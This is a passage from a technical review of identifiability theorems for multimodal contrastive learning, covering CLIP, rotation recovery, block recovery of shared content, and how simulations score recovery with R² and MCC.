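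Let $h_x = f_x\circ g_x$ and $h_t = f_t\circ g_t$ be the composite maps from factors to representations. Liu and colleagues argue that optimal encoders must satisfy $h_x = h_t$, and they call the common map $h$. Let $\mathcal L$ be the two-way loss per pair, that is, the sum of the loss for picking captions and the loss for picking images. Under this condition, their Theorem 4.1 states that for large batches of size $K$

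$$\lim_{K\to\infty}(\mathcal L-2\log K)+2\log|\mathcal Z|=\mathbb E_{z_x}\!\left[H\big(p(z_t|z_x),q_h(z_t|z_x)\big)\right]+\mathbb E_{z_t}\!\left[H\big(p(z_x|z_t),q_h(z_x|z_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $H$ with two arguments is the cross-entropy, and $q_h(z_t|z_x)$ is proportional to $e^{h(z_x)^{\top}h(z_t)/\tau}$. These are the same cross-entropies as in the single-encoder case, once for each direction, so the rest of the earlier proof carries over. Corollary 1 follows:

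$$f_x(x)=A z_x+c,\qquad A \text{ orthogonal}.$$

If the outputs have length one, the constant $c$ must be zero. The same result holds for $z_t$.

Corollary 2 covers factors in a convex body such as a box. The factors $z_x$ are uniform there, $p(z_t|z_x)$ is proportional to $e^{-\delta(z_t,z_x)/\lambda}$ for a distance $\delta$, and the loss uses the same distance. The conclusion is

$$f_x(x)=P z_x+c,$$

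where $P$ reorders the factors and rescales them, possibly with a change of sign. This would be component-wise recovery.

### Equal maps for unequal pairs

The extension from one modality to two relies mainly on the condition $h_x = h_t$, and the proof of this condition has a gap. Liu and colleagues derive it from a lemma that the normalised loss $\mathcal L - 2\log K$ has a minimum of zero, and that the encoders reach this minimum by giving both members of every pair the same vector while spreading the vectors evenly over the sphere.

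These two requirements contradict each other. Under the von Mises-Fisher distribution, any text can accompany any image, even if most combinations are very rare. If both members of every possible pair had the same vector, all images would share the vector of a single text, so the encoders would be constant and could not spread their vectors evenly.

Constant encoders give a normalised two-way loss of zero, since they score all $K$ captions equally, but the loss can go lower. For the circle of hues with $\kappa = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a common rotation brings it down to −3.09.

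Even so, the condition itself can be saved, by an argument that Liu and colleagues do not give. It starts from a known result that *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates for the two-way loss: the optimal similarity is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information, which is the same log-ratio that an optimal classifier learns in the two-view method of Gresele and colleagues. In the sphere model it equals $\kappa z_x^{\top}z_t$ plus a constant. With outputs of length one and $\tau = 1/\kappa$, optimal encoders therefore satisfy

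$$h_x(z_x,m_x)^{\top}h_t(z_t,m_t)=z_x^{\top}z_t+b$$

for some number $b$. The left side always lies between −1 and 1. Setting $z_t = z_x$ makes the right side $1+b$, so $b$ cannot be positive. Setting $z_t = -z_x$ makes it $-1+b$, so $b$ cannot be negative. Hence $b = 0$.

Now set $z_t = z_x = z$ again. An exact match has probability zero, but the equation extends to it by continuity. The two unit vectors then have a dot product of 1, so they must be equal. Therefore $h_x(z,m_x)=h_t(z,m_t)$ for every lighting and every phrasing, which means that the two maps agree and neither depends on the modality-specific factors. The vectors of a real pair still differ, because $z_x$ and $z_t$ differ.

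The argument depends on the fixed length of the outputs. Without it, the two encoders could offset each other's distortions, which a single encoder can't do. The image encoder could use $h_x(z)=Bz$ and the text encoder $h_t(z)=(B^{-1})^{\top}z$ for any invertible matrix $B$ without changing any dot product. For example, the image encoder might double the scale of position while the text encoder halves it. Recovery would still be linear, but not up to a rotation, and the two encoders would disagree.

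Trained models do not seem to satisfy the condition exactly. If the two maps agreed and $z_x$ and $z_t$ were both uniform, image vectors and text vectors would have the same distribution. But CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. The overview *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a derivation in which the two-way loss itself causes the gap by pushing the two distributions apart in the limit of large batches.

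The same overview notes that if the matrix of pointwise mutual information between all images and texts has rank above $d+1$, dot products of $d$-dimensional vectors cannot represent it exactly. In the sphere model with $N$ factors, the rank is at most $N+1$, so $N$ dimensions are enough. There is no comparable bound for real captions.

### Which distances fix the axes

In the main text, Corollary 2 allows any distance that comes from a norm. This is too broad because it includes Euclidean distance, which cannot determine the axes. The appendix restricts the choice to an $L^{\alpha}$ distance with $\alpha \geq 1$ and $\alpha \neq 2$, or the $\alpha$-th power of one, as in the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues from which Liu and colleagues take this step.

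The box version has a second difficulty. The derivation needs $z_t$ to be uniform as well as $z_x$. This holds exactly on the sphere, which has no edges. In a box, $z_t$ cannot lie beyond the walls, so values near the walls are less common than those in the middle. For a single factor between −1 and 1, with $\delta$ the absolute difference and $\lambda = 0.5$, the density of $z_t$ is about 0.54 in the middle and 0.36 at either end, whereas a uniform density would be 0.5 throughout. The appendix proves uniformity only in the limit $\lambda\to 0$, where the text's factors become identical to the image's.

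Zimmermann and colleagues noticed that the two members of a pair can have different distributions when the latent space is a box, and they avoid the problem by drawing mismatched examples from the uniform distribution. CLIP-style training cannot do this because it uses the captions of other images as the mismatched texts for an image. Corollary 2 therefore holds only approximately for any fixed amount of noise.

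### Unmixing CLIP's vectors

In simulations that met the sphere assumptions, Liu and colleagues found the linear relation that Corollary 1 predicts, with an R² of 99.5%. Nobody knows the true factors of web photographs, so they tested CLIP indirectly. They argue that if CLIP's vectors are a rotated copy of the factors, and the factors are independent, linear ICA should be able to undo the rotation. They used FastICA, which first rescales the data to equal variance in all directions and then rotates them until each output is as far from Gaussian as possible.

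For Corollary 2, Liu and colleagues first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of largest variance, and then FastICA. CLIP's outputs lie on a sphere rather than in a box, but they consider it reasonable to assume that a small region of the sphere preserves distances in the box. This can only be approximately true, because no region of a sphere is exactly flat. CLIP's dot product also corresponds to $\alpha = 2$, the one value that the corollary excludes.

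The sphere version has a more basic problem, which the paper does not address. Under its assumptions, the joint distribution depends only on $z_x^{\top}z_t$. Rotating both vectors by the same matrix leaves that product unchanged and keeps uniform points on the sphere uniform. The image and text vectors therefore have the same joint distribution for every rotation $A$. An unmixing algorithm takes only these vectors as input, so no algorithm can find the true axes, however much data it has.

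FastICA avoids this only if the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. The coordinates of a uniform point on a unit sphere are not independent: if one equals 0.9, the others must lie between −0.44 and 0.44. Liu and colleagues note that a sphere in $N$ dimensions allows at most $N-1$ independent variables. Such variables, like latitude and longitude on an ordinary sphere, are nonlinear functions of the coordinates, so a linear method can't recover them. A rotationally symmetric distribution that isn't confined to a sphere doesn't help either, because its coordinates are independent only if it is Gaussian.

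Real factors are unlikely to be uniform on a sphere, so FastICA could still work on CLIP if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the encoder stays roughly linear. But these conditions would be further assumptions, and together they contradict those of Corollary 1.

### Faces and few-shot classification

The first experiment uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. Liu and colleagues applied FastICA to the vectors of CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder and trained a decoder to reconstruct the photographs from the result. They then changed one component at a time and observed how the reconstructed face changed. They counted 16 components that each control a distinct attribute, compared with 8 and 15 reported for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, two methods built to separate factors, though they do not present this as a ranking. The images suggest that some directions in CLIP's space have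 a recognisable visual meaning. Because the count rests on visual judgement, it is harder to say whether these directions are the true factors. Traversals along random directions in the same space would be a useful comparison.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, using two labelled images per class. They tested it on ImageNet and on four shifted versions: newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and natural images chosen to be difficult. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet and the average accuracy on the shifted versions, both in percent.

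| Encoder | ImageNet, CLIP vectors | With FastICA | With PCA and FastICA | Shifted, CLIP vectors | With FastICA | With PCA and FastICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.95 | 34.06 | 34.12 | 15.77 | 17.25 | 18.99 |
| ResNet-101 | 37.64 | 39.58 | 39.86 | 22.03 | 22.93 | 25.29 |
| ViT-B/32 | 38.23 | 40.21 | 39.34 | 23.68 | 25.26 | 26.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.97 | 45.52 | 46.57 | 32.51 | 34.43 | 37.13 |

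(For ResNet-101 the paper prints a shifted average of 20.03, but the four scores behind it average 22.03.)

Both treatments help every encoder here, with sizeable gains under shift. But with one labelled image per class, FastICA alone lowers the shifted average for three of the four encoders, for example from 25.02% to 23.77% for ViT-B/16, while PCA with FastICA still raises it for all four.

Better accuracy would be indirect evidence of recovery at best, and it is even weaker evidence with the classifier Liu and colleagues use, which is logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Rotating the inputs and the weights in the same way leaves both the predictions and the penalty unchanged. The trained classifier is therefore equally accurate on the true axes and on any rotation of them, apart from small numerical errors.

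The gains must come from FastICA's other effects. It gives all the directions it keeps equal variance, which changes how the penalty affects them, and it discards the rest. FastICA alone kept 300 components, while the combined method reduced the vectors to 500 dimensions with PCA and then kept 160 components. Liu and colleagues used the scikit-learn version of FastICA, which already starts by keeping the leading principal components, so the earlier PCA step should make almost no difference. The two methods therefore differ mainly in whether they keep 300 or 160 components, rather than in whether they assume a sphere or a box.

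A simple control would rescale and truncate the vectors in the same way but omit FastICA's final rotation. By the argument above, accuracy should stay the same.

Liu and colleagues also added FastICA to Tip-Adapter, a method that classifies a new image partly by its similarity to stored labelled examples, and report better results across 11 datasets. They chose the number of components for each dataset, from 50 for satellite images to 350 for ImageNet. The training-free form of Tip-Adapter compares images by dot products, which a rotation also leaves unchanged, so those gains do not show whether FastICA found the right axes either.

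Liu and colleagues list their parametric assumptions as a main limitation because these may not strictly hold in real applications. They add that the assumptions generally can't be verified directly, since the process that generated the data is unknown. They therefore consider it reasonable to infer from consistent gains on practical tasks that the assumptions hold at least approximately. This inference fails for the linear classifier, because the same gains would appear if FastICA had chosen the wrong axes. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would make the classifier sensitive to the choice of axes. Correlating single components with labelled attributes would also provide a test that is sensitive to that choice.

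## Recovering shared content as a block

The theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes particular distributions for the factors and for how captions deviate from images. Another group of theorems assumes almost nothing about these distributions, but requires some factors to take exactly the same value in both members of every pair. Their conclusion is weaker, because training recovers these shared factors only as a group.

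### Content and style

The idea comes from work on single images. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied encoders trained on pairs made by augmentation. They call a factor "content" if the augmentation never changes it and "style" if the augmentation may change it. If the augmentation only recolours a picture and adjusts its brightness, shape and position are content, while colour and lighting are style. Adding random cropping makes position style too, because cropping moves the object within the frame. A factor that people care about can therefore be content or style, depending on how they make the pairs.

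ICA requires independent factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop that requirement, so factors may be correlated, for example if spheres are red more often than cubes. Content may also cause style, as when the kind of fruit in a picture influences its colour. They interpret the augmented picture as a counterfactual in which the content is the same but an intervention has changed some of the style.

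Without independence, the factors must be distinguished another way, here by whether they ever differ within a pair. This separates content from style, but it can't separate shape from position, because neither ever differs. The natural target is then to recover the content as a block. An encoder $g$ block-identifies the content $c$ if $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$.

The 2021 paper proves this in three settings: for a generative model fitted to the pairs, for an encoder that must be invertible, and for an ordinary encoder that maximises alignment and entropy. The third setting is closest to contrastive learning, and the multimodal theorem builds on it. In all three, the same mixing function produces both members of each pair.

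### Adding a second modality

Daunhawer and colleagues give each modality its own mixing function and its own modality-specific factors:

$$x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=f_2(c,\tilde s,m_2).$$

The running example fits this setting if the captioner occasionally gets the colour slightly wrong. The content $c$ then consists of shape and position. The style $s$ is the object's colour, and $\tilde s$ is the colour in the caption. Lighting ($m_1$) and phrasing ($m_2$) are modality-specific.

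Assumption 1 relates the caption's factors $z_2=(\tilde c,\tilde s,m_2)$ to the image's factors $z_1=(c,s,m_1)$:

$$p(z_2\mid z_1)=\delta(\tilde c-c)\,p(\tilde s\mid s)\,p(m_2).$$

The delta function $\delta$ puts all the probability on $\tilde c=c$, so the two items in each pair have the same content with probability one. The term $p(m_2)$ doesn't involve $z_1$, so the phrasing is independent of everything in the image.

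Under Assumption 2, a random set $A$ of style factors gets new values in each pair, and the other style factors keep their old ones. Every style factor must belong to at least one set that is drawn with positive probability, and the new values must have positive density throughout some neighbourhood of the old ones. Any positive probability is enough, however small, so colour is style even if the captioner gets the hue slightly wrong in only one caption in a million, and it is content only if the captioner never does.

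Shape and position may depend on each other, and colour may depend on both. Only the modality-specific factors must be independent of all the others. The model also requires continuous factors, a joint density that is smooth and positive almost everywhere, and two smooth mixing functions with smooth inverses.

### The theorem

Let $n_c$ be the number of content factors, which is two in the example. Both encoders are smooth maps with $n_c$ outputs between 0 and 1, so here their representations lie in the unit square. Suppose that they minimise the alignment-entropy objective, that is, the average distance between the two vectors of a pair minus the mean of the two encoders' entropies. Theorem 1 of Daunhawer and colleagues then states that

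$$g_1(x_1)=h_1(c),\qquad g_2(x_2)=h_2(c)$$

for invertible functions $h_1$ and $h_2$. Colour, lighting and phrasing do not appear on the right. The encoding size must equal the number of content factors, so whoever trains the encoders has to know that number or estimate it.

### Why lighting drops out

The proof first shows that the lowest possible value of the objective is zero. Entropy on the unit square is at most zero, and only the uniform distribution reaches that value. The distance term cannot be negative, so the objective cannot fall below zero.

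Encoders can reach this optimum with Darmois's percentile recipe. The first output is the percentile of the object's shape among all scenes, and the second is the percentile of its position among scenes with the same shape. Together, the two outputs are uniform on the square. The model assumes that the picture and the caption each determine shape and position, so both encoders can compute these outputs and agree on every pair. The recipe therefore gives a legitimate optimum when applied to the content factors, although it produced false solutions in ICA.

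Every other optimal pair of encoders must also reach zero, so their outputs must be uniform, and the image and text vectors must be equal with probability one for every image-text pair.

Suppose the image encoder's output changes with the lighting in at least one scene. If the light gets slightly brighter while the caption and all other factors stay fixed, the image vector moves but the text vector doesn't, because the caption doesn't depend on lighting. Within a short range of lighting levels, the two vectors can therefore agree at one level at most. Because the encoders and mixing functions are smooth, the vectors also disagree for similar scenes and captions. These form a small region in the space of all factors, and the region has positive probability because the density is positive. The average distance between the vectors is then above zero, so the encoders cannot be optimal.

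The penalty is easy to compute when position is the only content factor. Let position $p$ and lighting $\ell$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and give each encoder one output. If both encoders output $p$, the objective is zero. If the image encoder outputs $0.8p+0.2\ell$ instead, the average distance between the two outputs is 0.067. The image outputs are also more concentrated near the middle, which lowers their entropy to −0.098, and the objective rises to 0.116. The text encoder could reduce the distance to 0.05 by using the average lighting value of 0.5 and outputting $0.8p+0.1$. But its outputs would then cover only 80% of the interval, and the objective would rise to 0.21.

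The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the text encoder's output cannot depend on phrasing. Colour needs a modified argument because the caption mentions it. Suppose the text encoder's output changes with the colour in the caption. With positive probability the captioner alters the colour, and the altered value can lie anywhere in a neighbourhood of the true one. For a fixed image, the text vector would then vary between captions while the image vector stayed the same, so the two would disagree with positive probability. Fixing the caption and varying the image's colour gives the same result for the image encoder. Daunhawer and colleagues take this step from the single-encoder proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues, and it also works for two encoders.

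What remains is a function of content alone, and the proof ends by arguing that this function is one-to-one.

### Factors that depend on each other

The exclusion argument works as long as lighting can still vary when everything else stays fixed, even if lighting and the caption are dependent. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, use this to prove a version of the result for two or more views in which all factors may depend on one another, as long as their joint density is positive almost everywhere. For example, captioners may use terser phrasing more often for dark scenes. But if the phrasing determined the lighting exactly, both encoders could recover the lighting, and it would in effect be shared content.

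Strictly, the theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues is not quite a special case of the later theorem of Yao and colleagues, who describe it as one. The later theorem requires the image's colour and the caption's colour to have a joint density, and they have none when captions usually give the exact colour and only sometimes alter it. The exclusion argument still holds, because it uses only the captions in which the colour changes.

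By the theorem, the encoder doesn't respond to lighting when the content is fixed. But if lighting depends on content, a regression can still predict some of the lighting from the representation. For example, if bright light is more common for objects on the left, the regression can use the position. The same is true of colour if shape or position influences it. Being able to predict lighting from the representation therefore doesn't prove that the encoder responds to it.

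### Too few or too many outputs

The condition on encoding size matters whether the encoding is too small or too large. With a single output for two content factors, both encoders could output the percentile of shape and ignore position. The objective would be zero, as it would be for the percentile of position or of any mixture of shape and position. The encoders would still exclude colour, lighting and phrasing, but they would no longer recover all the content.

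With three outputs, encoders that use only content cannot bring the objective to zero. The outputs of a smooth function of two variables form a surface in the three-dimensional cube. A surface has no volume, so the entropy is minus infinity and the objective is infinite. To fill the cube, each encoder must also use another factor. Colour is a good candidate if it is usually correct in the captions, since it spreads the outputs while adding little distance between paired ones. The exclusion proof does not apply here, because it relies on the two vectors agreeing on every pair.

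A discrete content factor causes the same problem even when the number of outputs is right. If the renderer could draw only cubes and spheres, content would fill only two curves in the unit square, one for each shape. Curves have no area, so an encoder with a finite objective would again have to use another factor. Daunhawer and colleagues list the assumption of continuity among the limitations of their theorem, and this limitation is serious for captions because words are discrete.

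Yao and colleagues also prove a theorem that doesn't require the content size to be known. Each encoder has as many outputs as its view has factors, here four for the picture (shape, position, colour and lighting) and four for the caption. A learned binary mask selects which outputs to align. A separate entropy term, applied after a further transformation, ensures that the four outputs together lose no information. Among all solutions that minimise the loss, the method picks the one with the largest masks. Masks of size three would work only if picture and caption agreed on something besides shape and position in every pair. They don't, so each mask selects two outputs. The method still requires the total number of factors behind each view, which for photographs is hardly easier to find than the number of shared factors.

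### What stays scrambled

The theorem puts no restriction on $h_1$ and $h_2$ beyond invertibility, and the objective cannot restrict them further. Passing both outputs of any optimal encoders through the same smooth, area-preserving map of the square keeps the vectors of every pair equal and the outputs uniform, so the objective stays at zero. It therefore cannot distinguish the original encoders from the transformed ones, however much training data there is.

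Suppose, for instance, that shape and position are independent and uniform, and that the encoders output exactly these two numbers. A twist of the largest disc inside the square, much like the spiral that first illustrated block recovery, rotates each point by an angle proportional to its squared distance from the centre. The angle reaches a full turn at the disc's edge, where a little smoothing joins the twist to the unchanged corners. The twist preserves areas, so the twisted encoders are also optimal. A linear regression on their outputs explains only about 20% of the variance in position, whereas a sufficiently flexible nonlinear one explains all of it. The twist could have any number of turns, so the theorem also gives no bound on how many labelled scenes the nonlinear regression would need.

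If shape and position are dependent, some mixing of the two is unavoidable. Outputs that are uniform on the square are independent, but if one output tracked only shape and the other only position, the outputs would be dependent. The objective therefore rules out component-wise recovery of dependent content. Yao and colleagues make this point about uniform representations in general, which is why their second theorem applies the entropy term only after a further transformation. In the percentile recipe, the second output mixes shape and position because it gives an object's position relative only to objects of the same shape.

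At zero loss the two encoders agree on every pair, so both modalities scramble content in the same way, with $h_1(c)=h_2(c)$ for all content $c$. This is a stronger result than the theorem's statement suggests. If someone used labelled captions to fit a nonlinear regression that predicts position from the text vectors, the regression would also work on image vectors, without any labelled images.

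Later theorems recover more than a block of shared content, but they need different assumptions because alignment and entropy alone are not enough. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) first recovers shared factors in blocks, then recovers both shared and modality-specific factors component by component by requiring a sparse causal structure. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) proves that both content and style are identifiable from several domains of data if the styles are distributed differently enough across them. It does not assume that the factors are statistically independent.

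### How the assumptions compare

The table sets the spherical theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues beside the block theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues.

| | Rotation theorem | Block theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of factors | Uniform on a sphere | Any smooth density that is positive almost everywhere |
| Dependence between factors | Only what the sphere imposes | Allowed within content and style, and from content to style |
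| Changes within a pair | All factors can change, with a von Mises-Fisher distribution | Content never changes; every style factor sometimes does |
| Modality-specific factors | None | Allowed, if independent of the rest |
| Mixing functions | One, injective | Two, each smooth with a smooth inverse |
| Encoding size | Matches the whole latent sphere | Number of content factors |
| Objective | InfoNCE with unlimited mismatched examples | Alignment-entropy objective |
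| Recovered | All factors, up to rotation or reflection and scale | Content only, up to any invertible map |

The block theorem and the rotation theorem apply to different data, so the block theorem is not just a weaker, more general version of the rotation theorem. With von Mises-Fisher pairs, no factor keeps exactly the same value across a pair, so every factor is style. There is then no content for the block theorem to cover, although the rotation theorem guarantees that all factors are recovered up to a rotation. Pairs with identical content violate the diversity condition of Zaliaduonis and colleagues, and without that condition an encoder that distorts the factors can achieve a lower contrastive loss than every rotation.

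Image-caption data probably lie somewhere between the two. Daunhawer and colleagues acknowledge that measurement errors or occlusions can break the exact match of content, and they suggest studying factors that the two modalities share only approximately. Under the strict definition, if captions ever place the object slightly off its true position, position becomes style and shape is the only content factor left. Optimal encoders with one output would then discard position completely. With two outputs they would most likely keep it, since they need a second factor to fill the square and encoding position adds very little distance between paired outputs.

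## Numerical simulations and how recovery is scored

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the factors, the pairs and the mixing function, so they can satisfy a theorem's assumptions exactly or break them one at a time. Most tests of the contrastive theorems use the same procedure, taken from earlier work on nonlinear ICA.

### The recipe

Zimmermann and colleagues use ten factors and proceed as follows.

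1. Draw a vector of factors, for example uniformly from the unit sphere or from a box.
2. Draw its partner from a distribution centred on it, such as a von Mises-Fisher distribution with $\kappa = 1$.
3. Pass both vectors through a fixed network with three hidden layers and random weights, which plays the part of the renderer. Its activation function (the leaky ReLU) only shrinks negative numbers, so it loses no information. The experimenters also control the condition number of each weight matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch, so that no layer nearly flattens a direction. This keeps the network invertible.
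4. Train an encoder, also a network with leaky ReLUs, with a contrastive loss. It receives only the outputs of the random network.
5. Compare the encoder's representations with the true factors.

Daunhawer and colleagues adapt the setup to two modalities. Each observation depends on five content, five style and five modality-specific factors, all normally distributed. Each modality has its own random network and encoder. They make the second member of each pair by keeping the content factors and adding normal noise to each style factor with a set probability. Each encoder has five outputs, as the block theorem requires, and they train the encoders for 300,000 steps on batches of 6,144 pairs.

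The simulations use a random network that maps 15 numbers to 15 others as a stand-in for any smooth invertible mixing function. The data contain no objects or sentences, so these tests can check a theorem's reasoning but provide little evidence about photographs.

### Three scores

The R² score of a regression is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_n (z_n-\hat z_n)^2}{\sum_n (z_n-\bar z)^2},$$

where $z_n$ is the true value of a factor in test case $n$, $\hat z_n$ is the regression's prediction from the representation, and $\bar z$ is the factor's mean. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

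Linear R² measures how well a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, plus a constant, predicts the factors. Any invertible affine map of the factors scores 1, even one that skews them severely. Daunhawer and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which can also fit nonlinear relationships. It predicts a factor from labelled examples, giving more influence to those with similar representations, and penalises overly complicated fits. With enough examples, any smooth invertible map of the factors scores highly, so the method suits block recovery.

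MCC looks at single outputs. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) gives the usual definition, which in this notation is

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\mathrm{corr}(z_i,h_{\pi(i)})\right|,$$

where $d$ is the number of factors and $\pi$ assigns a different output to each factor. The score ignores order, sign and scale. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation it penalises curvature, while a version based on rank correlation tolerates any distortion that preserves the order of values.

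Three earlier examples show how the scores differ. Let position and colour be independent and uniform, and suppose there are unlimited data.

| Representation | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs, one of them cubed: $(-2c,\ p^3)$ | 0.92 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Rotation: $(0.8p+0.6c,\ -0.6p+0.8c)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Area-preserving twist of the square | 0.20 | 1 | 0.41 |

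The rotation has the higher linear R² and the separate outputs have the higher MCC, so neither score is just a stricter version of the other. The encoder with an MCC of 0.80 mixes both factors in each output, so an MCC that seems good does not guarantee that the encoder has separated the factors.

Both scores remain standard. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC for component-wise recovery and R² where only subspace recovery is expected.

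### Testing the rotation theorem

Zimmermann and colleagues set a lower reference point for recovery scores by scoring the raw observations against the factors, without an encoder. This untrained baseline reaches a linear R² of 62% to 68%, so the random mixing network is only moderately nonlinear, and an encoder that scored 70% would barely improve on the baseline. They also train the same kind of encoder with the true factors as targets, which gives an upper reference point. This supervised encoder reaches at least 99.6%, which shows that the architecture can undo the mixing.

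The table gives their linear R² in percent beside that of Liu and colleagues, who ran very similar tests with two modalities. "Similarity" refers to the similarity function used in the loss. The dot product suits pairs drawn from a von Mises-Fisher distribution, and the squared $L^2$ distance suits pairs drawn from a normal distribution.

| Factors | Changes within pairs | Outputs | Similarity | Zimmermann and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
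|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on sphere | von Mises-Fisher | Sphere | Dot product | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Uniform on sphere | Laplace | Sphere | Dot product | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Uniform on sphere | Normal | Sphere | Dot product | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Uniform in box | Normal | Unbounded | Squared $L^2$ | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| Uniform in box | Laplace | Unbounded | Squared $L^2$ | 99.6 | 92.2 |
| Uniform in box | Laplace | Unbounded | Cubed $L^3$ | 99.7 | 99.1 |
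| Uniform in box | Normal | Unbounded | Cubed $L^3$ | 99.7 | 91.2 |
| Normal, on sphere | Laplace | Sphere | Dot product | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| Normal, on sphere | Normal | Sphere | Dot product | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| Laplace, unbounded | Normal | Unbounded | Squared $L^2$ | 98.1 | 88.5 |
| Normal, unbounded | Normal | Unbounded | Squared $L^2$ | 98.8 | 89.2 |

Only the first row meets the assumptions of the rotation theorem. Violating them makes little difference with one encoder, and some mismatched settings score higher than the matched one. The concentration of the pairs may explain this. In ten dimensions with $\kappa = 1$, the average dot product between a factor vector and its partner is only 0.10, so a pair carries little information. At $\kappa = 10$, the average is 0.63. Raising $\kappa$ to 10 with the loss still set for $\kappa = 1$ increased the R² to 99.9%.

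Liu and colleagues conclude from the results in their column that violated assumptions do not significantly affect performance. This seems too generous, because the share of variance that a linear regression does not explain rises from 0.5% in the matched setting to 11.5% in the worst one. Their table has no baselines, but if raw observations scored about 62% in their unbounded setting too, as they did for Zimmermann and colleagues, an R² of 88.5% would close about 70% of the gap between raw observations and the supervised encoder. The 98.1% in the other column closes 96% of that gap. Linear recovery seems less robust with two encoders, at least when their outputs are unbounded.

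Even with one encoder, this robustness is limited. Zimmermann and colleagues gradually concentrated the factors around one point of the sphere or the centre of a box. R² stayed high at first, then fell sharply once the factors were less spread out than the changes within pairs. For example, if all objects stand within a centimetre of one another and partners typically differ by ten centimetres, a true partner is no closer than an unrelated picture, so the contrastive task contains almost no signal.

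### The same encoders scored by MCC

To test component-wise recovery, Zimmermann and colleagues drew the factors uniformly from a box. Raw observations had an MCC of 47%, and supervised encoders reached 99.9% or more.

| Outputs | Changes within pairs | Similarity | MCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Laplace | $L^1$ | 98.6 |
| Box | Cubed $L^3$ | Cubed $L^3$ | 99.9 |
| Box | Normal | Squared $L^2$ | 99.8 |
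| Unbounded | Laplace | $L^1$ | 98.6 |
| Unbounded | Normal | Squared $L^2$ | 58.3 |
| Unbounded | Laplace | Squared $L^2$ | 59.7 |
| Unbounded | Normal | Cubed $L^3$ | 43.8 |

The first two rows meet the theorem's assumptions. The others suggest that, in practice, it is enough to either confine the outputs to a box or use a similarity that matches the pairs and has no rotational symmetry. When both conditions are missing, MCC drops to between 44% and 60%. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to the rotational symmetry of the normal distribution, in the data or in the loss. By a rough estimate, a random rotation of ten factors would score about 50%, so these encoders seem to have found the axes no better than chance.

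Yet the linear R² in exactly these three settings is 99.6% or 99.7%, so a linear probe could read off every factor almost perfectly.

### A violation that does matter

In all the mismatches above, every factor can still change within a pair. Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested the case where one factor stays fixed. They drew points uniformly from a sphere in three dimensions, formed pairs using a von Mises-Fisher distribution, and applied five mixing functions, ranging from no mixing to a random invertible network. When every coordinate could change, linear R² was 0.99 or 1.00 for all five functions.

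They then held the first coordinate fixed within each pair. R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the mixing functions, and to 0.72 for the fifth, with large differences between runs. Without any mixing, the observations are the factors themselves, so an encoder that copied its input would have an R² of 1. The trained encoders averaged 0.06, so the factors were harder to recover linearly from their outputs than from the original data.

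An encoder can have a low linear R² and still retain the shared coordinate. The encoder described earlier, which ignores longitude and wraps latitude once around a circle, has a linear R² of 0.20 averaged over the three coordinates. This is within the measured range, but a nonlinear regression could recover the latitude almost completely.

Their corrected loss, which compares each point only with mismatched points that share the fixed coordinate, raised R² to 0.60–0.65 for the four mixing functions with the lowest scores. For the fifth, it gave 0.62, below the ordinary loss's 0.72. Encoders built to mirror the inverse of the mixing function reached at least 0.88, but nobody knows that inverse for photographs. The robustness in Zimmermann's and Liu's tables is therefore weak evidence of robustness on data in which pairs share some factors exactly, as the block theorem assumes.

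### Content, style and what a regression can infer

Daunhawer and colleagues scored their encoders with kernel ridge regression on held-out data. They varied the dependence between factors by allowing correlations within a group and by letting content influence style. In the second case, each style factor was a random weighted sum of the content factors plus noise.

The modality-specific factors had an R² of 0.00 in every setting. The table gives the other R² scores, averaged over three runs. Its last three columns are from a further test.

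| Dependence | Noise probability | Content | Style | New content after swap | Old content after swap | Style after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Within groups | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Content influences style | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

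Without dependence, the encoders kept all the content and nothing else, as the block theorem predicts. This still held with more style or modality-specific factors, although the loss fell more slowly. The slightly lower content scores of 0.95 seem to come from the modality-specific factors, since removing them while keeping two separate mixing functions brought the scores back to 0.99 or 1.00.

When content influences style, a regression can partly predict style from content, so the style score could be high even if the encoders captured only content. The score of 0.87 therefore does not by itself contradict the theorem. If the noise and the content factors all have unit variance, a random weighted sum of five content factors accounts for 78% of a style factor's variance on average.

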